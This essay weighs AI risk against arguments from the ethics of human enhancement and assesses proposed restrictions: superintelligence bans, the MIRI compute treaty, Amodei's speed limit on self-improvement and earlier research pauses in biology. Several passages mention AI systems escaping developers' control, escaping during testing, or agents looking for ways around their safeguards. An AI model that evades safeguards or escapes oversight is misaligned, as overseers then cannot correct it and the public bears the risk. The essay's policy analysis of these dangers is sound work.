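*Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu, 2011) defines "Ultimate Harm" as making worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. A few states acquired the power to do this in the mid-20th century, with nuclear weapons. Persson and Savulescu expect many more people, perhaps millions, to acquire it this century through biological weapons, nanotechnology, cyberterrorism or artificial intelligence. Cognitive enhancement would add to the danger by speeding up the science behind such weapons. Persson and Savulescu therefore call for research into moral enhancement, meaning drugs or genetic changes that would make people more altruistic and just.

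Persson and Savulescu's argument relies on the claim that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them to the same extent. Anyone who drives in a crowded city could kill several people on any day, but few drivers ever have the chance to save as many. Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century, and ending it took a ten-year campaign that had to reach every country. English settlers, by contrast, had needed no medical research to spread the disease with infected blankets. Persson and Savulescu compare a human life to a house of cards, which falls if you remove one card.

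If they are right, a technology that makes everyone more capable will help the few who want to destroy more than the many who want to protect. This argument applies to AI as directly as to memory drugs.

Persson and Savulescu first claimed only that scientific progress is worse "in one respect", because it makes the misuse of powerful weapons more likely. They later speculated that since about the middle of the last century, technological progress has been for the worse all things considered, as long as people cannot handle such weapons responsibly. But they did not conclude that science should stop. They see almost no chance of taking away the destructive power that people already have, and they think the search for moral enhancement depends on further science.

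Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, answered an earlier version of their argument. She thought it left them in a bind, because they seemed to want science to slow down for safety and speed up for moral enhancement. She also thought they undervalued the benefits. They had compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain, small because people already have a high quality of life. At those odds, the gain would have to be worth more than half of everything we have, so a small one is not enough. But Fenton points out that progress could bring very large gains to people who live with disease, disability or failing crops. Refusing enhancement would not guarantee survival either. If climate change threatens humanity, as she thinks it may, cleverer scientists might be our best chance of stopping it.

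Persson and Savulescu replied that even a very slight risk of a major catastrophe deserves special weight. *The current debate* (2012) judges their defence largely successful but says they left unanswered one of Fenton's objections, about what moral enhancement itself requires. They do address the bind she described in their reply to another critic, the philosopher John Harris, where they ask why science cannot continue, with some of it directed towards moral enhancement. That position is consistent, but it gives up on making people safer by slowing science down. Giving special weight to catastrophic risks is harder to defend, because the risk of a catastrophe that cleverer people would have prevented deserves the same weight.

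Their remedy, making people morally better, would reduce the risks of AI less than those of enhancement. If everyone were kind and just, nobody would use a model to make a weapon, but kind and just people could still build a system that escaped their control. To prevent that, developers would have to give the machine good dispositions. This may be easier than changing human nature, since developers choose how to train a model and need nobody's permission to alter it. It may also be harder, because we already partly understand human moral psychology.

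### The enhanced rat race

Enhancement could also leave people behind without killing anyone. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, imagines that enhancements improve as fast as phones and cameras do. After five years an enhancement would look clumsy, and after ten it might no longer work. People couldn't always replace an old enhancement with a newer one. Parents can choose an embryo only once. A brain implant may work only if a child receives it while the brain is still developing, and scars from the surgery may rule out a better implant later. People now have perhaps 20 or 30 years at the height of their powers relative to others. Sparrow fears that this would shrink to two or three years in their early twenties, after which they would fall further and further behind younger rivals.

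Sparrow calls this an "enhanced rat race". Someone who wanted a better memory for its own sake would still fall behind in competition for jobs and positions of responsibility. If she lived longer, she would spend more years out of date. Yet each person has good reason to accept the enhancement, since anyone who refuses falls behind immediately. He concludes that people might rationally prefer to prohibit enhancements that nobody can update, even if those enhancements would benefit each user considered alone.

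Sparrow does not apply this argument to every enhancement. If progress took decades, obsolescence would feel much like ordinary ageing. If enhancement made society so rich that people no longer had to compete, the race might end, but he doubts that it would, since past technological progress has not ended competition. The argument is most persuasive for rapid improvements that people cannot reverse or replace.

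Frontier models do improve about that fast, but whether they create the same problem depends on how people use them. If accountants use a model as a tool, a 60-year-old can switch to the newest version on the same day as a 25-year-old, so AI might even narrow the gap between generations. If the model replaces accountants altogether, both become obsolete at once, as does everyone who trains for the profession later, whereas in Sparrow's race each cohort at least leads for a time. Still, losing a livelihood to a machine is much the same harm as losing it to a cleverer graduate, and the same remedies, such as taxes and retraining, are available in both cases.

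### Beings who count for more than we do

Moral status is how much a being counts in its own right compared with others. Most people think a sheep counts for something and a person for much more. In *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Buchanan doubts that enhancement could raise anyone above the status of a person. In his discussion, a person is anyone who can reason about what to do and take part in holding people to account, and everyone who reaches that threshold has equal status. We don't think people who reason much better than others count for more, and someone who reasoned better still would be "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being".

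In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar (2012) replies that there may be further thresholds above ours. He compares moral status to the introductory, intermediate and advanced classes at a language school, where small differences in ability don't change a student's class but large ones do. Similarly, rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more. Agar thinks there is probably a fourth status for beings far above us, whom he calls post-persons, because there is no limit to how much practical reasoning could improve. He adds that we can't describe what would qualify them, because anyone who fully understood the required kind of reasoning could do it and would therefore be a post-person too.

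The inference from three cases to a fourth is not very strong. Agar compares it to the search for intelligent life on other planets, where scientists have only one known case to reason from. But the steps from rock to sheep to person each brought a new ability, first feeling and then practical reasoning, and it isn't clear that much more reasoning would be another new ability.

Agar worries about what post-persons would be entitled to do to us. He assumes that they would always treat us exactly as we deserve. We think it permissible to sacrifice a few people in an extreme emergency, for instance to stop a nuclear reactor from destroying a town, but not merely to gain some benefit. Yet we do sacrifice monkeys for benefits when we research human diseases. By the same reasoning, post-persons might be entitled to experiment on us, or to use our brains and bodies in ways we can't foresee. Our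 only complaint would be against whoever created them. Since nobody has a duty to create post-persons, Agar concludes that we should not risk creating them, even if the danger is only moderately likely.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, objects that monkeys are badly off partly because people mistreat them, whereas Agar's post-persons mistreat nobody. To make the comparison, we would have to know how monkeys would fare among humans who always treated them justly, which might include compensating them. Even if ordinary people were worse off, the lives of post-persons might be good enough to justify creating them. Douglas imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add humans to a world that contains only other animals. The animals would be worse off, but it is not at all clear that adding us would be wrong. Douglas (2013), in *Human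 enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, also argues that ordinary people could lose some of their immunity to permissible harm without the overall distribution of that immunity getting worse.

Others have challenged Agar's choice of whose interests to protect. *Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’?* (2013) accepts that post-persons are possible but finds his argument biased in favour of ordinary persons. *Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?*, a reply to one of Agar's books, argues that we would have a reason to prevent such people from existing only if they would harm us impermissibly, which they would be unlikely to do. This seems too quick, because if a change would expose me to lethal experiments, I have a reason to oppose it even if the experimenters would be within their rights.

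The following analysis of AI is original. Buchanan and Agar both discuss personhood in terms of cognitive abilities, so a machine that could reason about what to do and answer for its conduct might count as a person by that standard. Many people would object that a person must also be able to feel, and nobody has a reliable test for feeling in a machine. If AI systems did qualify, their number might matter more than their individual moral status. A company could run ten million copies of one model, and if each copy had the status of an ordinary person, their combined interests might outweigh those of a large city's residents, even if none of them were a post-person.

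Agar's advice is also easier to follow for AI. Douglas notes that people who became post-persons would benefit, if they remained the same individuals, because others could no longer sacrifice them so easily. Refusing someone an enhancement she wants therefore deprives her of that benefit. Declining to build a machine with moral status doesn't deprive any existing person of a higher moral status, although people may lose whatever useful work the machine would have done.

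### Sudden catastrophe and gradual collapse

The comparison with enhancement also depends on how an AI catastrophe would happen. In the usual picture, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord had described an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Under Kasirzadeh's alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken the systems that society depends on, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Vredenburgh gives nuclear war as an example of decisive risk, because a few people have central control of the weapons and could start a war deliberately. Her example of accumulative risk is a financial crisis, which no single bank causes alone.

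Fragility can build up unnoticed. Suppose the electricity grid, the payment system and the telephone network each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in any year. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same year is one in a million. Now suppose their operators connect all three to the same AI software, so that a failure in any one brings down the others. The chance of losing all three rises to about 3 per cent, about 30,000 times as high, although none has become more likely to fail on its own.

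Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with an imagined 2040 in which fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Governments spy on their citizens, who trust them less and less. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. People could perhaps manage any one of these troubles, but each makes the others harder to deal with. The scenario is a thought experiment with no probability attached. Its least certain step is the last, a permanent collapse. Many societies have recovered from wars, plagues and financial ruin, so we need a further reason to believe that this one would not.

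Accumulative risk closely resembles the competitive harms of enhancement. In Sparrow's rat race, nobody intends the outcome, and each step makes sense to the person who takes it. A company that automates its customer service does no more wrong than a student who takes a stimulant before an exam. The harm arises when many people or companies do the same, and nobody can trace a particular loss to any one of them. A superintelligence that seized control would be different. The closest case in the enhancement debate is Persson and Savulescu's madman with a doomsday weapon, but he is a human being who intends the harm.

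Accumulative harm is more familiar, but that does not make it milder. Vredenburgh points out that it could continue even if AI stopped becoming more capable, because it comes from how widely people use the systems and how closely they connect them. It may also come with little warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks gradually reduced the cash they held in reserve. This seemed safe for a long time because a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failures prompted stricter rules. Vredenburgh therefore recommends testing the resilience of whole social systems, much as central banks now test whether banks could withstand a sudden shock.

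### Making people cleverer instead

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest enhancement as a possible way out of the danger from AI, because much more intelligent humans might be able to work out how to make superintelligence safe. This assumes that enhancement is less dangerous than superintelligence, which is reasonable if superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe. Enhanced researchers would have human feelings, nobody could copy them overnight, and they would die too if their work went wrong. But Persson and Savulescu's warning also applies to them, because people clever enough to make superintelligence safe would probably also be clever enough to build it sooner. If Agar is right, they might even become post-persons, though that would take a far greater change than producing exceptionally good scientists.

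Time is a more practical difficulty. If enhancement has to begin with embryos, it would take about 25 years before the first enhanced people could do much research. On the mortality figure in Bostrom's model, nearly half of the people now alive would die in that time. If the enhanced researchers then made a launch completely safe, people now alive could expect about 768 more years of life on average, on Bostrom's other figures. That is clearly better than the alternatives if superintelligence has a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone today, since launching now would give them 14 years and never launching would give them 40. But if the risk is 50 per cent and ordinary research lowers it by 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's wait of 9.4 years gives them about 910 years without any enhanced researchers. People who count only the living therefore have reason to wait for cleverer humans only if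 they share something like Yudkowsky's pessimism. Those who also care whether humanity survives might wait at a much lower risk.

### Which differences change the argument

The speed of AI, the number of its copies and its lack of human sympathy affect the argument only by changing how likely harm is and how many people it reaches. If a memory drug and an AI model each had a 1 per cent chance of causing the same million deaths, it would hardly matter to the victims, or to a regulator, that the model lacked sympathy or that its owner had copied it. In reality these features make harm from AI more likely and more widespread, perhaps by an enormous factor. A ban might therefore be right for a model even if it would be absurd for a drug, but someone could reach that conclusion by the same weighing of harms and benefits that Douglas demands for enhancement.

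Extinction calls for different rules because nobody could correct the mistake or compensate the victims. But those rules apply to any technology that might cause it, including, if Persson and Savulescu are right, a drug that made every biologist a genius. The important distinction is between harms humanity can survive and harms it cannot, and AI has come closer to causing the second kind than any enhancement now in use.

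AI harms differ in kind from enhancement harms because AI can do harm that no human intended. The maker of a drug that helps a soldier kill can say that the soldier chose to do it. A developer whose system acts on its own can't say this, because no other person stood between the developer's decision and the harm. Existing rules already cover such cases. Someone who keeps a tiger is responsible for what it does and has to build the cage before it arrives. These duties are stricter for developers of AI agents that can look for ways around their safeguards, because the developers must guard against those attempts as well as accidents.

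The other difference in kind is that no human being gains the new capacity. A woman who wants to take a drug to improve her memory can claim authority over her own body and mind. A government that forbids it has to answer that claim as well as show that her improvement would harm others. An AI company can appeal to freedom of inquiry and trade, and patients can appeal to the cures they might lose, but no one can object that a limit on training models stops her from improving herself. So at the same level of risk to third parties, the liberal presumption against interference is weaker for AI than for enhancement. If AI systems came to have moral status, part of this difference would disappear, since they would gain from their new capacities, but Agar's argument against creating such beings would then also apply.

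These two differences affect how much justification a restriction needs and who is accountable for the harm, but they don't show that the harm outweighs the benefits. For example, we let zoos keep tigers, even though nobody can reason with a tiger, because we think a good enough cage makes the risk acceptable.

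## Which restrictions the arguments would support

People who agree that frontier AI is dangerous have proposed restrictions ranging from a two-week wait inside one company to a worldwide halt lasting decades. A reason for one of these restrictions isn't always a reason for the others.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument supports a worldwide ban on superintelligence, but not on translation software. Someone who puts the risk at 5 or 10 per cent has reason to delay, but only while the danger removed by each extra month outweighs what is lost by waiting. The complaint that nobody has asked the people at risk, which Häggström illustrates with his taxi example, supports a halt until they are asked, and no longer applies if they accept the risk. Fear of misuse supports controls on who can use a model and for what. A limit on training would do little to reduce accumulative harm from systems already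 in use.

### Prohibition until conditions are met

Tens of thousands of people signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and the public supports it. The first condition addresses the fear of extinction, and the second addresses the objection that the public has not consented. Both must be met, so neither an excellent safety case nor public support would be enough for a company to proceed.

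The scientific condition could be very hard to meet. Scientists would have to agree that a system is safe before anyone has built it, perhaps based on studies of weaker systems or a theory of how such systems behave. If neither ever persuaded them, the ban would be permanent in practice. A law based on the statement would also have to specify who decides whether a consensus exists and how many scientists can disagree before it no longer counts as one.

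*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of the British Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by their colleague Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Miotti thinks governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar in the United States, would ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

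Their bill defines superintelligence in two ways. One covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which closely fits the argument from extinction. The other covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This standard is far lower than what most people who fear extinction have in mind, and current frontier models may already meet it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, by its sponsors' own account. This is a good objection to the broad definition, because the bill also requires the agency to supervise the destruction of superintelligence, and hospitals could lose systems that threaten nobody's survival. Legislators could answer it by keeping only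 the narrow definition, but they would then need a safe way to test whether a system could disempower humanity.

### A worldwide halt

After world leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the superintelligence race, Aguirre (2026), writing on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) offer the most detailed one, a draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

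Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's statute, and even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the limit to train. People could keep using the models they already have.

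Governments can enforce such limits only if they know where the chips are. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, so the coalition would locate existing chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored building.

A limit on computation loses its effect as training methods improve. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, then after about six years and eight months a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 10^26 today. The draft therefore also restricts research on AI algorithms, and inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find violations. This is its most intrusive part, because a scientist can break such a rule with an idea and a few colleagues. A government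 would need a very strong reason to police ideas in this way, such as near-certain extinction, and a modest risk of misuse would not be enough.

The MIRI researchers acknowledge that their agreement would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, give up America's technological lead and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They still prefer it to a race. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, since society takes strict measures against dangers hundreds of times less likely, as in the nuclear industry. That comparison supports strict rules, but most governments with nuclear reactors license them instead of banning them. Justifying a halt requires the further claim that no rules could make superintelligence safe at present. The researchers make this claim on the grounds that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align such systems.

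People who reject that claim may still want governments to be able to halt frontier AI development. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call the necessary laws, monitoring and institutions an "Off Switch", and distinguish building one from using it. They favour using it eventually, for decades if necessary, but someone who thinks the danger is slight today could support building it as a precaution. The drawback is that a government would gain the power to monitor every large group of chips, even if it never ordered a halt.

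### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. His November 2026 outline for legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators working inside the companies. It also includes a speed limit on AI that helps build its own successors, and more general measures to pace development.

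The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the speed limit Amodei recommended is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve future ones. Suppose that, without the wait, a model takes 120 days to produce its successor, and each successor does the same job in half the time. The cycles then take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days, and so on, and add up to less than 240 days no matter how many there are. In reality, chip shortages or slow experiments would interrupt the series, but humans might have lost track long before then. A 90-day wait after every model would limit a company to about four cycles a year, and a 60-day wait to about six, however fast its AI worked.

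Anthropic's self-imposed wait of 14 days between steps would allow 26 steps a year. The Straits Times attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to pressure on AI companies from investors and rivals, and Amodei says the wait may grow. Because the limit applies only to the number of steps, a company could comply and still produce one dangerously large improvement.

Amodei's plan depends on weighing harms against benefits and on an estimate of how quickly researchers learn. In his September essay, he argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years. He doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work.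 Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei offers little argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A series of 90-day waits might be enough if the safety work needs one or two years, but a single 90-day wait is far too mild if it needs ten.

### Pausing late or pausing now

Bostrom would instead pause development briefly once a highly capable system exists. The MIRI researchers estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause, so even his short pause might need China's agreement.

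A late pause also needs good timing. *AI pause the case for ASAP* argues that nobody can stop at exactly the moment it becomes important, because a pause takes time to work and development continues in the meantime. The essay also argues that an early pause would make another more likely, rather than making people less willing to stop later, because they would have seen that it can be done. OpenAI's reported pause in training after the July break-ins shows that one company can stop when something goes badly wrong, but stopping a whole industry based on a forecast would be much harder.

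Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. The value of the pause therefore depends on how the Chinese government would respond.

### What a delay has to achieve

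A restriction is proportionate only if it reduces the danger by enough to justify the harm it causes, and if no milder measure would do as well. For an upper estimate of that harm, suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all of the world's 170,000 daily deaths from the day it arrived, and that a delay in development would postpone its arrival by the same amount. The table assumes a population of 8 billion and shows how far the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction to save as many people now alive as would die because of it.

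| Length of delay | Deaths during the delay | Fall in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 7.1 million | 0.09 percentage points |
| 90 days | 15.3 million | 0.19 percentage points |
| Two years | 124 million | 1.6 percentage points |
| 20 years | 1.24 billion | 15.5 percentage points |

A 90-day delay is easy to justify on these figures. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5 per cent should accept the delay if it cuts that risk by about a twenty-fifth. A 20-year halt is harder to justify. If the risk is 10 per cent, the halt would lose more lives than it saved even if it eliminated the risk. If the risk is 50 per cent, the halt would have to reduce it to about 34 per cent to save as many lives as it lost.

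The MIRI researchers, who think a 10 per cent risk is enough to justify a halt that could last decades, could reply that the table leaves out everyone who would be born if humanity survived, and that it treats killing a person as no worse than failing to cure one. They could also reply that its medical assumption is far too optimistic, especially as doctors could keep using existing AI during the halt. If superintelligence would prevent only a fifth of deaths, the 20-year halt would need to lower the risk by about 3 percentage points. But anyone who supports so long a halt at a 10 per cent risk has to rely on at least one of these replies.

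Whether a milder measure is enough depends on the danger. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, which are programs that detect attempted misuse. That restriction suits the danger of misuse because it keeps the models from people likely to misuse them and ends when the safeguard works. It would not stop a model from escaping during testing. Preventing escape requires secure computers and close monitoring of the company's own systems, and Anthropic says it used a six-week delay in training partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. If a superintelligence could defeat any such safeguard, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the only sufficient restriction would be not to build it.

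### Dangers that a restriction creates

A restriction can increase the danger if only careful developers obey it. In an invented example, a careful company has a 70 per cent chance of building superintelligence first, and a careless rival has a 30 per cent chance. The careful company's system would have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the rival's a 20 per cent chance. The total risk is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 20, or 9.5 per cent. If only the careful company pauses for a year, its system's risk falls to 2 per cent, but its chance of being first falls to 40 per cent, and the total risk rises to 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 20, or 12.8 per cent. If a law makes both companies pause, and the extra year cuts the rival's risk to 10 per cent, the total falls to 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10, or 4.4 per cent.

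Careless rivals may justify a wider restriction rather than none. Amodei describes a six-week delay as "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that a company acting alone couldn't delay much longer without falling behind. A national law could require a longer delay, and an international agreement an even longer one. The MIRI researchers expect even an agreement between the United States and China to fail within a couple of years unless other countries join or the coalition can stop them from developing frontier AI.

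Prohibition may also drive research into secret laboratories. Fewer outsiders could then notice a dangerous mistake, and governments that suspected each other of cheating might race even harder. Inspections would reduce this danger but make other secrets harder to protect.

Enforcing a halt would concentrate power too. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would at first be the only members of the council governing the agreement, and the coalition could disrupt forbidden projects if other pressure failed. Barnett and Scher rated four possible futures on dangers including "lock-in", by which they mean a harmful political order that nobody can change.

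| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and worldwide halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government races for dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of two people who favour a halt. The low rating for the risk of war is the most doubtful, since it seems to assume that the major powers agree. Trying to shut down a project in a nuclear-armed country that refused to join could be extremely dangerous. They are more candid in giving lock-in a medium rating, which suggests that a halt would need courts, published decisions and some way for smaller countries to object.

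Voluntary pacing concentrates power in companies. Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself, and argues that regulation can change the incentives that produce the race. Amodei's proposed law would partly address this objection by letting outsiders check what the companies do. But if the leading companies help write the rules, they may choose ones that new competitors can't afford to follow.

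Bostrom fears that a campaign for a pause could backfire, causing leading companies to unite in opposition, play down the danger and sideline safety researchers. The reaction so far has been different. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, although neither had to give anything up to do so.

### Would development resume?

Bostrom also worries that a pause presented as a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. Humanity would then never receive the benefits of superintelligence. *Bostrom goes unheard* lists a declining economy and growing exposure to other catastrophes as possible results of going too far. A reply in the same discussion is that most of those catastrophes have other remedies, so only the protection AI adds to those remedies should count in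 its favor.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks there is a low chance that a pause in AI development would last an extremely long time. She thinks people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters expect, and she sees no reason to assume that later generations would be less able than we are to decide when to restart. She compares the worry to that of a man on fire who doesn't want anyone to put him out in case he can never get warm again. She also considers the stakes of regulating AI too much "minuscule" compared with those of regulating it too little.

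In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous blogger wolajacy (2026) argues against a pause. The blogger claims that progress depends on cheaper computing in the long run and rising investment in the short run, and that a pause would frighten away investors, whose money might not return for a long time. The blogger concludes that never building superintelligence would be worse than taking a moderate risk of extinction now.

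This plausibly explains why a six-month pause might last much longer, but not why it would last forever. Suppose a training run costs $10 billion today and the price of computing halves every two and a half years. In 25 years the same run would cost about $10 million, which a university could afford. A permanent ban would have to become stricter every decade to keep working. So Grace is probably right that "forever" is unlikely, at least without a government powerful enough to control computing everywhere. But a 25-year pause could still last the rest of a seventy-year-old woman's life.

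How much permanence matters depends on two numbers. Let *q* be the chance that a pause never ends, and *L* the share of the future's value that humanity would lose without superintelligence. Suppose a pause that does end cuts the risk of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent. If a good future with superintelligence is worth 1, extinction is worth 0 and a permanent ban prevents extinction by AI, then pausing is better when

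(1 − *q*) × 0.95 + *q* × (1 − *L*) > 0.90.

If a future without superintelligence is worth nothing, *L* is 1 and the pause is worthwhile only if *q* is below about 5.3 per cent. If such a future is half as good, the limit rises to about 11 per cent. If it is more than nine-tenths as good, even a permanent pause is worthwhile. So Grace's claim that overregulation matters very little is correct if she is right about *q*, or if life without superintelligence would still be very good. Someone who thinks that most of humanity's potential depends on superintelligence can accept her estimate of the danger from AI and still insist on knowing how a pause would end.

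### Earlier pauses in research

Biologists have paused or tried to pause their own research several times, and these cases offer some evidence about whether pauses end. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared creating bacteria that could spread drug resistance or cancer. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules matched to the danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them in later years. By 1982, patients with diabetes could buy insulin made by modified bacteria.

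This precedent supports Grace's argument, since the pause lasted about seven months and the benefits arrived soon afterwards. But the scientists at Asilomar could use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, and AI developers have no equally simple way to make a capable model harmless if it escapes. Genetic engineering was also still a small academic field in 1974, so its leaders could agree on a pause without having to answer to shareholders or compete with a rival superpower's industry.

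Research that makes viruses more dangerous, known as gain-of-function research, has been paused three times since 2012. In January 2012, influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in work that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals, but the pause lasted about a year. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. This pause at first affected 21 projects, and officials later exempted about half. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a case-by-case review. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new suspension while officials wrote a stricter policy.

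These pauses lasted longer than planned or were reimposed, though none of the earlier ones became permanent. The exemptions also show how hard it is to write a definition that covers dangerous experiments but not useful ones, a problem the Sanders bill shares. The American pause is a limited guide to AI policy because it worked by withholding public money. Anthropic and OpenAI raise their money from investors and customers, so the government would have to forbid their work instead of ceasing to fund it.

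Heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA that children inherit and pass on, gives Bostrom's worry more support. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison for three years. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called for a global moratorium on using the technique to create children. They suggested perhaps five years initially, not a permanent ban. Governments never adopted a binding global moratorium, though many countries' laws prohibit the practice. In May 2025, three scientific and industry organisations, including the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy, called for a ten-year moratorium.

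Six years later, the proposed five-year moratorium had thus become a proposal for ten more years. The technique's safety problems were still unsolved, so the extension doesn't show that the moratorium failed, though it may be a sign of inertia. Few people have a pressing need for the technique, since most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead, whereas demand for AI is enormous. The 2019 proposal resembles Bostrom's pause more than a ban on research, because scientists could still study edited embryos in the laboratory as long as nobody started a pregnancy. Studying AI in the laboratory is riskier in one respect, because the system might escape, which an embryo in a dish can't do.

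In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. The molecules of life have a left- or right-handed form, and a mirror bacterium would have all of its molecules reversed. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it, so it could spread almost without resistance. The group, which included scientists who had been working towards mirror life, recommended that nobody create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence contains the same kind of condition.

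The warning about mirror bacteria came when they were probably at least a decade away and no industry depended on them. Scientists can also make useful mirror molecules chemically, so they lose little by not creating a living mirror organism. AI companies, by contrast, have already invested hundreds of billions of dollars, and their current products are steps towards the system that others want to forbid. The mirror-life case is good evidence that researchers will sometimes give up a goal because of a danger nobody has yet observed, but it is too recent to show whether their restraint will last once the work becomes easy.

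In these cases, work resumed fastest where many researchers were impatient to continue and could agree on safety rules. AI has far more impatient researchers and investors than any of the biological fields had, which supports Grace's argument. But AI has no agreed equivalent of the weakened bacteria. This supports Bostrom's argument, because officials who can't tell when a system is safe may keep extending a pause. A law could reduce this risk by specifying what evidence would end the pause and by having the pause expire unless legislators voted to renew it. However, the pause could then expire before the safety problem was solved.
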